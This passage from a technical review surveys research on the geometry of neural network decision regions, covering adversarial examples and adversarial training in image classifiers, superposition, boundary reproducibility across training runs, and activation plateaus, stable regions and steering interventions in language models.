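Salvatore and colleagues first tested a WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but none under attack. The samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. The TwoNN estimates were at least 500 for the samples and about 20 for the photographs. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The team calls this gap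 "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. It proposes that the gap gives rise to adversarial examples, because a region that fills nearly all of pixel space passes close to every image.

Strictly speaking, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for any network. The output changes continuously, so an image's probability, if above 0.9, stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The TwoNN estimates are consistent with this, since they kept rising with the logarithm of the number of samples. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, which can depend on the samples' starting points.

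### How much the starting noise contributes

Pure noise already spreads evenly over every direction. For *N* samples with *D* independent coordinates of equal variance, the participation ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

It is slightly less than *D* because a finite sample contains chance correlations. The table compares this figure for a million noise images with the reported values.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Photographs of one class | Region of a standard network | Pure noise |
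|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | 131,000 |

The starting noise alone would therefore give the values reported for standard networks. Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues support this. The samples' variance along most directions is around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise (1/12, or 0.083). Their frequency spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. On a standard network, the ascent apparently moves each image so little that the result is still noise.

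A control experiment raises the same doubt. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, gives a similarity score to any picture and caption. Salvatore and colleagues searched for pictures that scored at least 0.6 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and then did the same for a string of random letters. The participation ratio was about 90% of the available dimensions in both cases, so it reveals little about how the model represents bedrooms. The threshold was also far above normal scores. A photograph that matches a vague caption typically scores about 0.3, and white noise scores 0.25, so the sampled region contains few if any ordinary photographs.

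A direct test would be to start the ascent from photographs and measure the dimension again. Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs but reported only the distance the images moved, which was slightly shorter than when the ascent started from noise.

From random starting points, the ascent reached 90% confidence for all ten classes, and on the standard network it needed only a short step. Every class therefore has high-confidence regions close to typical points in pixel space and far from any training image. This finding does not depend on the dimension estimate.

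### Random cuts through pixel space

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated the dimension of a class's region without using noise. Two flat sets in a *D*-dimensional space usually meet if they extend far enough and their dimensions add up to at least *D*. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane almost always meet, but two lines almost always miss each other. Fort and colleagues cut pixel space with random flat sets, each passing through a training image from outside the target class, and searched each cut for an image that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of at least 50%. If cuts of dimension d* are just large enough for the search to succeed, the region has about D − d* dimensions.

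For a ResNet20 with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, cuts of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which implies that the regions have more than 3,000 dimensions. Starting points from other distributions gave the same result, so the starting noise cannot fully explain the high values.

This method is ambiguous in a different way, because its theory defines the effective dimension by how large the region looks from the starting image. A small region can therefore count as high-dimensional if it is close. The cuts confirm that class regions come close to nearly everything in the space, but not that they fill it.

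### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to link the dimension of a region to its distance from other images. They replace the region with a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of the pixel cube and ask how far it is from another random point. Along each axis, the average squared difference between the two points is 1/6. The D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute their full share. In the other *d* directions, the typical distance from the centre is √(d/6), and the ellipsoid's effective radius *R* covers part or all of it. This gives

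average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

With D = 3,072, d = 3,060 and a radius of 15 in every direction, the first term is 2. The second is (22.6 − 15)², or about 57.5, so the distance is the square root of 59.5, or about 7.7.

| Dimensions of the region | Average squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,500 | 263 | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 60 | 7.7 |

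The formula gives the right trend but overestimates the size of an adversarial change. Changing every pixel value by 8/255, the usual limit, moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Even the 3,060-dimensional region in this example is over four times as far away. Real regions are not randomly placed ellipsoids, and the distance from a photograph to its nearest boundary depends on their detailed shape.

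### Eighteen networks compared

If the hypothesis is correct, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The participation ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio still ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The most robust networks averaged about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

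Some classes in those networks had much lower values. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from these three classes looked like the animals. These low ratios are harder to attribute to the starting noise, because the ascent had turned the noise into recognisable images. In the networks with the lowest dimensions, the ascent covered a squared distance of around 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images.

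Some of the fall in dimension may come from the threshold of 0.9. Standard networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 95% or more, but robust ones typically give them 60% to 70%. The threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks and probably excludes most of the photographs they classify correctly.

This also makes the distance to the region a poor guide to robustness. In the most robust networks, the ascent moved images by about 24 when it started from noise and by only slightly less when it started from photographs. Yet these networks still misclassify more than a quarter of test images under attacks that change each image by at most 1.74. An attacker only has to make a wrong class the most likely one, which can happen long before its probability reaches 90%.

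Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend. Among WideResNets of different widths, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Both trends can hold, because these networks were not adversarially trained and robustness to random corruption is different from robustness to attacks. But lower dimension does not always make a network more reliable.

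The papers also disagree about the participation ratio of photographs. Fort and colleagues give a ratio of about 260 for one class of CIFAR-10, which would put the most robust networks level with real images. But they also report that 98 components hold 90% of a class's variance, so the ratio can be at most 98/0.81, or about 121. The other estimate, about 10, is much more plausible.

### The boundary around a photograph

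Paiton and colleagues directly measured the decision boundary near photographs by searching for the nearest boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples with perturbations of length up to 0.5. The table shows each network's accuracy after a change of a given length along the direction in which the boundary is closest, and along the direction in which it is tenth closest.

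| Change to the image | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 along the closest direction | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.25 along the tenth | 10.48% | 90.83% |
| 1 along the closest direction | 0% | 36.33% |
| 1 along the tenth | 0% | 73.57% |

Interpolating between the reported accuracies puts the standard network's typical boundary distance at about 0.11 in the closest direction and 0.17 in the tenth, about 1.6 times as far. If the boundary were a single flat surface, at least one of any ten mutually perpendicular directions would meet it at least √10 (about 3.2) times as far away as its nearest point. So either the boundary bends around the photograph or several pieces of it lie nearby, which is possible with nine other classes.

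The boundary's curvature helps to show whether an image has several separate pieces of boundary near it or one boundary wrapped around it. Curvature in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle. Paiton and colleagues count it as positive where the boundary curves around the photograph and negative where it curves away. They measured it in networks with smooth neurons, because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces. At every boundary point, the curvature was positive in some directions and negative in others, but near photographs the average in standard networks tended to be negative. This makes several nearby pieces somewhat more likely than a single surrounding boundary.

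The boundary was also more curved at adversarial examples than between two test photographs, and more curved in adversarial directions than in random ones. Paiton and colleagues take the slow, smooth growth in distance as evidence against older ideas that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets or result from sharp spikes in the boundary.

These measurements fit the geometric claim. Thousands of directions lead off the manifold, and the boundary is very close in at least dozens of them. But this closeness doesn't establish the cause, because untrained networks with random weights also have nearby boundaries.

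### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training replaces the usual loss with

L = (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ( f(x′), yᵢ )

where the maximum is over all images x′ within a chosen distance of the training image xᵢ. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. In practice, the computer runs a short attack on each image in a batch and then adjusts the weights to give the altered images their correct labels. It repeats the attack at every step, because the weakest directions change as the network learns. Ordinary training has no loss terms off the manifold, and this method puts them where the current network performs worst.

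Changing the training method for Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 increased the typical distance to the nearest boundary from about 0.11 to about 0.84 and lowered ordinary accuracy by four to five percentage points. It also made the boundary flatter, particularly near the photographs. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than switching to a WideResNet with 70 layers did.

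In most cases, adversarial training also increased the variety of classes near a photograph. The wrong answers near a deer, for example, were spread more evenly over the other nine classes. Paiton and colleagues suggest that nearness in the network then corresponds less closely to similarity in meaning, even though the training moves the boundary farther from the photograph.

Image classifiers are still far from fully robust to perturbations that do not fool people. The highest robust accuracy that Salvatore and colleagues give for a single network is 71.07%, for a network from 2023. This figure is an upper limit, because it counts only the failures found by a fixed set of strong attacks, and better attacks could find more.

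According to Salvatore and colleagues, the leading methods also train on extra images from diffusion models. In the SineNet experiment, 66 million ordinary training images barely improved robustness because they all lay on the manifold. Extra images are more useful in adversarial training, where the loss also includes a ball of nearby points around each image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's covering bound suggests that these balls can never fill the space around the data, so any success outside them depends on how the network generalises.

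### Superposition as a rival explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to overlapping features instead of missing data. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Normally few of them are active at once, and the network suppresses the slight interference. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the target feature.

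Experiments tested the link between feature packing and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack more of them into each dimension, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training led them to pack fewer features into each dimension. The causal link therefore runs both ways in these small networks.

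In ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test the link between superposition and robustness in only one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. These reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition, though the measure is indirect. A strong multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

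This account partly overlaps with the geometric one. A network can tolerate interference because combinations of many active features rarely occur in training, so the attacker again exploits a region without data. The two accounts differ on the remedy. If superposition is the main cause, a network needs more dimensions or fewer features, and making it robust will use up capacity. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

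### Agreement between separately trained networks

Training may still produce similar boundaries where the data constrain them poorly. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* by training each of several CIFAR-10 networks more than once from different random weights. They chose three training images at random, took the plane through them, and recorded each network's prediction at 2,500 points on it. Most of these points are blends of photographs, so they lie off the manifold but between real images. The reproducibility score is the share of points on which two networks agree, averaged over 500 planes.

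The scores need a baseline because both networks usually classify the three photographs correctly, which already makes them agree on much of the plane. Test accuracy is a useful comparison because two networks that are each wrong on 5% of photographs can disagree on at most 10%. The table applies this calculation to the networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

| Network | Test accuracy | Disagreement on the planes | Largest possible disagreement on test images |
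|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 16.3% | 9.4% |
| VGG | 93.13% | 19.1% | 13.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 33.5% | 35.9% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 24.9% | 49.0% |

ResNet-18 and VGG, both convolutional, disagree more often between photographs than their accuracy would allow on photographs, as the geometric claim predicts. The other two networks are too inaccurate for this comparison to settle the matter. But even off the manifold, two ResNets agree at 84% of the points, so something other than the photographs' labels must influence both networks' predictions.

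A network's architecture strongly influences where its decision boundaries fall. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar boundaries, while vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks differed from them and from one another. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so what they learn from one part also affects how they respond to other parts. Wider convolutional networks had more reproducible boundaries, perhaps because the random starting values of many neurons partly average out.

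The training method also affects the boundaries. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where nearby weights also give a low loss, raised agreement between ResNet-18s from 83.74% to 87.22%. Training a network to copy another network's outputs made its boundaries more like the other's in nearly every case. Somepalli and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s of different widths on data with 20% of the labels wrong. Networks just wide enough to fit these labels had fragmented regions that changed from run to run, while much wider networks, which also fit the labels, had smooth and reproducible regions.

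Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, trained each of several networks ten times and compared the resulting predictions on 100,000 generated images resembling CIFAR-10. Disagreement fell with longer training and more training data, and rose when some of the labels were wrong. This would be expected if the data gradually fix the boundary near the data manifold. Adversarial training increased disagreement, although it adds training points in the space around each image. It also lowered accuracy, so disagreement may have risen because the networks made more errors, and different ones. Even on real test images, two networks of equal accuracy can give different answers, which *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) calls churn.

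Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five random starts and found that the distance from a given image to the boundary varied less between networks than between images. Fort and colleagues found that two separately trained ResNets had class regions of similar effective dimension. But when they averaged the predictions of several networks, the regions shrank. For small groups, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as it would if each network's regions were randomly oriented. Separate networks may therefore have regions of similar size, at similar distances from an image, but in different places, which would help explain how Nakkiran could find attacks that fooled only one network.

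### Predictable answers on unfamiliar images

Networks can behave quite uniformly farther from the data. Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of photographs and examined how networks classified points on planes through the resulting images. The decision regions were large and smooth, with few boundaries. The researchers call this uniformity inevitable in high dimensions and prove that a network whose output varies slowly gives nearly the same output on most images of random pixels.

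The theorem requires the output to change by at most *L*/√*n* per unit of distance, where *n* is the number of pixel values, and is informative only if *L* is small. In the standard ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues, changing the image by a distance of 0.11 can lower the probability of the correct class from near 1 to about one half. For this network, *L* must be over 200, which makes the bound useless at *n* = 3,072, so the theorem does not explain the observed uniform regions for networks with adversarial examples.

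Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, predictions tend to approach the "optimal constant solution", the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% for each class of CIFAR-10. The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text, in convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions. With one of these losses, the network also predicts its own uncertainty, and this grew on unfamiliar inputs, which a general shrinking of the outputs would not explain.

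Kang and colleagues trace the pattern to the geometry of the hidden layers. During training, the activations and the weight matrices come to occupy low-dimensional subspaces that largely overlap. Activations from an unfamiliar image lie more outside the weights' subspace, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. If the weights respond to 20 of 500 directions, for instance, a random activation has only √(20/500), or one fifth, of its length in those directions. In later layers the signal from the image fades, and the constants each layer adds dominate the output. In the networks they examined, these constants alone gave almost exactly the optimal constant solution.

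Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become extremely confident far from the data, as an input's length grows without limit. Kang and colleagues used rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches and other inputs of ordinary size, so both results can hold for the same network.

The pattern can make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. On unfamiliar images the predictions moved towards these averages, so the system declined to answer more often. A standard classifier with the same options never declined, because declining was never the correct answer in its training data. The choice of loss can therefore change how a network behaves where it has no data, even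 when performance on familiar images is similar.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial inputs are an exception. The signal doesn't fade under an attack, because the attack changes the input in the direction to which the network responds most strongly. Low confidence also doesn't determine where the boundary lies. When all ten probabilities are close to 10%, tiny differences decide which is the largest, so two networks can both have suitably low confidence but predict different classes. In standard networks, confident regions are also a short step away, as the ascent from noise showed.

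## Experiments that perturb language-model activations near and between real ones

Researchers can study a hidden layer away from the data by writing an activation into the network directly, instead of searching for an unusual input that produces it. In the basic experiment, a model processes a prompt, and the researcher records the last token's residual stream after an early layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, this activation is a list of 768 numbers. The researcher changes the list by a measured amount, puts it back in place of the original (activation patching), runs the remaining layers and records how much the output has changed.

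In their *Interim research report* on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in random directions without changing their length. The next-token probabilities hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by two thirds of its length. They call this stable region around an activation an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. This control is essential because random changes have little effect in high dimensions, as the noise tests on image classifiers showed. That applies to both real and artificial activations, so it can't explain why only the real ones have plateaus.

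The plateaus are regions of low sensitivity with an edge, and the output still changes slightly within them. Heimersheim and Mendel measured the change with the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero for identical probabilities and never negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change, and a tenth of the change gives a hundredth of the divergence. Any smooth response therefore looks flat at first. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-shaped curve even when they changed activations after the last layer, where no later layer could correct the change. When they measured the ordinary distance between final-layer activations instead, the region before the jump had a gentle slope. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also reports that small perturbations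 had effects in the middle layers proportional to their initial size.

### Stable regions between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined the space between real activations. Let A and B be the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer. They replaced A with

A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of *t* between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's output moved from its original value. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The model's likeliest next word was "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. Along the path, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. For two prompts about a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of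 dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first two activations lie in different stable regions and the second two probably share one.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models the curves were nearly straight. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. In OLMo-7B, the outputs on planes through three real activations blended smoothly early in training and later separated into patches with sharp borders. Training therefore changed how the model responded to mixtures of activations, although the loss measured only its predictions on real text.

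In a ReLU network, a path enters a new linear region whenever a neuron switches on or off. The models in this study use smoother neurons, but each has a gate whose sign still largely determines whether a signal passes. Between two unrelated prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, but the path usually crossed only one boundary between stable regions. The number of linear regions is therefore a poor measure of the number of different behaviours.

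It is less clear what the stable regions represent. Janiak and colleagues associate them with meaning, but after one layer a token's vector still depends heavily on the token itself. The prompt pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, and those with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. Many of the regions may therefore correspond to words rather than meanings. The prompts about mist and dust suggest that similar words can share a region, although the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger models.

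The jump tends to come about halfway along the path. In GPT-2, Giglemiani and colleagues found the steepest change after 52% of the path on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Because they chose both ends at random, the average would be expected to fall near 50% even if the individual jumps were widely scattered. The small spread shows that most jumps came close to the midpoint, roughly where a nearest-neighbour rule would switch. When the path led from a real activation to an artificial one, the average rose to 65%, so the region around the real activation extended farther in that direction.

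### How the layers form a plateau

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced these curves through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. The size of this effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, though early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

Weak effects can add up over several layers. Suppose a point lies a fraction *t* of the way from A to B, and each layer changes that fraction to 3t² − 2t³. A point at 0.4 then moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers, while a point at 0.6 ends at 0.97. The two points started close together on either side of the middle, but the first now gives almost the same output as A and the second almost the same output as B.

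To find which component produces the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the output of every feed-forward block with its average over the whole path, and the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same with attention, which brings in information from other tokens, had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector, produced almost the same curves as the original.

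*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a fixed vector to the residual stream and tracked the vector's effect through the later layers. The component along that vector shrank exponentially, and the stream returned towards its original direction.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a kind of correction that occurs on ordinary, unperturbed text. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. It can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models have stable regions without it.

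### Real and synthetic activations

Plateaus might surround any point whose statistics roughly match those of real activations. To test this, Giglemiani and colleagues compared real GPT-2 activations with three kinds of synthetic ones. The first came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The other two were sums of vectors from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. One matched how often each vector is normally active, and the other also matched the angles between the vectors.

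They moved every activation towards a random one and recorded how far it moved before the final layer's output changed by a fixed amount. Real activations moved the farthest. The sums that ignored angles moved the least, while those that matched the angles moved about as far as the draws from the normal distribution. Neither the covariance nor the list of components in a sum fully captures what the later layers respond to.

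Finlayson and colleagues found a similar distinction in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B. They drew a circular path through two activations and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of it. A strongly stretched section, or barrier, usually separated two real activations. Two synthetic activations usually had no such barrier between them, even when they matched the mean and covariance of real ones. A random real pair had a higher barrier than a random pair of these matched synthetic activations 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

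A normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations has the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis gives the same result for both. The models' layers nevertheless respond to them differently. Training has therefore adapted the layers to finer structure than these linear measurements detect, which is consistent with real activations occupying a thin, curved region within the space the normal distribution covers.

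### Interference as a possible cause

The leading explanation is that later layers learn to suppress the interference between overlapping features in superposition. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. Suppose 100 features are active, each with strength 1, and a later layer reads the value of an inactive feature. The value should be 0, but the overlaps typically add up to an error of √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. If each layer doubled this error, it would exceed the strength of an active feature after three layers.

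*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a feed-forward layer can reduce such errors by moving values near 0 closer to 0 and values near 1 closer to 1. A network with *d* neurons per layer can carry out long computations on roughly d^1.5 yes-or-no features by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct errors, provided that few features are active at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that would be about 262,000 features when *d* is 4,096. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

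This kind of correction would produce plateaus. A small random perturbation would change many features slightly, and the next layers would remove the changes as if they were interference. A larger one would push some feature too far to be corrected, and the output would change abruptly. The loss never includes the perturbed activations, but it penalises errors from interference on real text, and a network that learns to remove those errors could also learn to remove an experimenter's noise.

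Superposition may not be necessary. A reader argued in a comment on the interim report that any model that answers correctly on many slightly different inputs must be insensitive to small variations. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero at each step, so some of the activations it trained on were noisy. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama models were trained without it and also have stable regions.

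### Concept directions and their mixtures

If the later layers correct errors feature by feature, a perturbation along one feature's direction should leave the plateau at a shorter length than a mixture of two features' directions, because the mixture splits its length between the features and each stays below its threshold for longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

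They obtained 33 concept directions by subtracting average activations. For gender, for example, they compared prompts such as "He ran home" with "She ran home". The others included wealth, sentiment, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They then rotated an activation *a* towards a direction *u* of length 1, perpendicular to *a*:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

where ‖a‖ is the length of *a*. The result has the same length for every angle α. They made this change after an early layer and measured how far the output of the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest response along the less responsive one.

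Let α₁ and α₂ be the breaking angles for two perpendicular directions, and let α be the breaking angle for a mixture of them. The angle φ sets the proportions and is 45 degrees for an equal mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent *p* in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. With *p* = 2, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30 degrees, so the two directions have no special status. With *p* = 3, the mixture breaks it at 34 degrees. As *p* grows without limit, this angle approaches 45 degrees, and in that limit each direction has its own independent threshold.

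The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO method searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. Random differences are averages of differences between unrelated activations. The last column gives the result of applying the median *p* to the 30-degree example.

| Directions | Mean *p* | Median *p* | Equal mixture breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.42 | 2.30 | 31.5° |
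| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 | 31.0° |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 | 30.9° |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.02 | 30.1° |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 30.1° |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 | 29.8° |

The effect is small, about one and a half degrees for concepts, but consistent. The mean for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. When the researchers gradually turned the concept directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their stable regions, so its plateaus may depend on the version or the method.)

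An exponent above 2 matters because superposition requires the response to single out more directions than the layer has dimensions. With p = 2 it cannot do this, because the squared response in any direction is a weighted average of the squared responses along at most *n* perpendicular axes, where *n* is the width of the layer. In a small artificial network with known features, the same method gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. These fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned, so the figures for language models may be too low. However, preliminary searches for directions with high exponents also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

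Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation changed the model's output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that both movements also subtract the original activation, which makes the result flawed evidence for special directions. When they instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. The rotation method avoids this problem because rotating by a given angle removes the same share of the original activation in every direction.

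*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that direction matters, using a different kind of experiment. Models had to report where a concept vector had been inserted into their activations. They did far worse with random vectors of the same length. Qwen located 0.84% of these, LLaMA 6.71% and Gemma none. The models also reported an insertion no more often with random vectors than when nothing had been inserted.

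### Inside and beyond the plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect general learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to the manifold after small changes move them off it. Under any of these explanations, the network's response close to a real activation is not arbitrary. Nearly all of the displacement from a random rotation points off the data manifold, yet the later layers learn during training to reduce its effect. This contradicts the strong form of the geometric claim, that nothing constrains the network off the manifold.

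The neighbourhoods are wide but fill very little of the space. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the directions within 40 degrees of a given activation make up about one part in 10¹⁴⁹ of all directions. Even 15 trillion such neighbourhoods would cover less than one part in 10¹³⁵. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so it lies far outside that activation's plateau.

The later layers have some influence there too, since Finlayson and colleagues saw them move even randomly directed vectors towards real activations. But such a vector can end up near a real activation that is unrelated to the prompt, and measuring distances and stretching doesn't establish whether the resulting answer is appropriate. These studies also perturb one trained model at a time, so they can't show whether separately trained models would have boundaries in the same places. Somepalli and colleagues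 tested this for image classifiers.

Testing random and concept directions also reveals little about the worst case. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) instead searched for the most effective changes and could control up to about 100 of the following tokens by altering the activations of a single token.

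## Experiments that patch or steer language-model activations

Researchers who want to explain or control a language model usually change its activations much more than a small rotation does. In activation patching, they copy part of an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. This vector is usually the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) mention experiments that multiplied the strength of a feature by up to 15. They asked whether activations altered this way still resemble real ones, and whether it matters if they don't.

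### Combining parts of two activations

Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 from the centre. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of such patches land outside it. If they lie only on the edge, almost every patch misses the edge, half landing outside it and half inside.

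Grant and colleagues prove that if a set of activations lacks any combination of the values its coordinates take, some patches will leave the set. A convex set, meaning one with no dents or holes, can therefore contain all its patches only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the three-neuron layer, for example, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the activations (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Copying the third entry of the second activation into the first gives (1, 2, 1), which lies in the empty space between the two walls.

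They also measured this divergence for three common methods, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud must travel to form the other. The first method shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B by their average difference between two conditions. The second replaces the same model's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The third, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, learns a rotation of activation space that puts a variable of interest into its own group of coordinates, then patches only that group. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not make the methods invalid.

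### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on the computation. If the next layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, and *v* is a direction for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. The probe trained on 500 activations had thousands of such directions if its free weights stayed at zero. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers depend only on the sign of a value. A patch may then combine a strong value of one variable with a weak value of another, a pairing that never occurs in real data, without changing the output.

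Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that real inputs leave inactive. The patched point (1, 2, 1) does this if the three-neuron network was trained only on inputs with *p* greater than *q*. The score, a₁ − a₂ + c·a₃, is c − 1 at this point. With c = 5, the patch changes the answer from B to A. An experimenter might conclude that the network uses the third neuron to recognise class A, although that neuron was zero in every training example and *c* is still at its random starting value.

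The example in the paper has four inputs and three ReLU neurons, whose outputs are summed to give a score. A positive score means class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the score from 0 to 0.5. The intervention appears to work only because of a neuron that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which supplies the whole score but is zero for all the natural activations of both classes.

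Moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations returns the score to 0. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But that mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class A activations, and the network does not assign it to class A either. An average of real activations can be unlike any of them, which matters for steering because researchers usually build steering vectors from averages.

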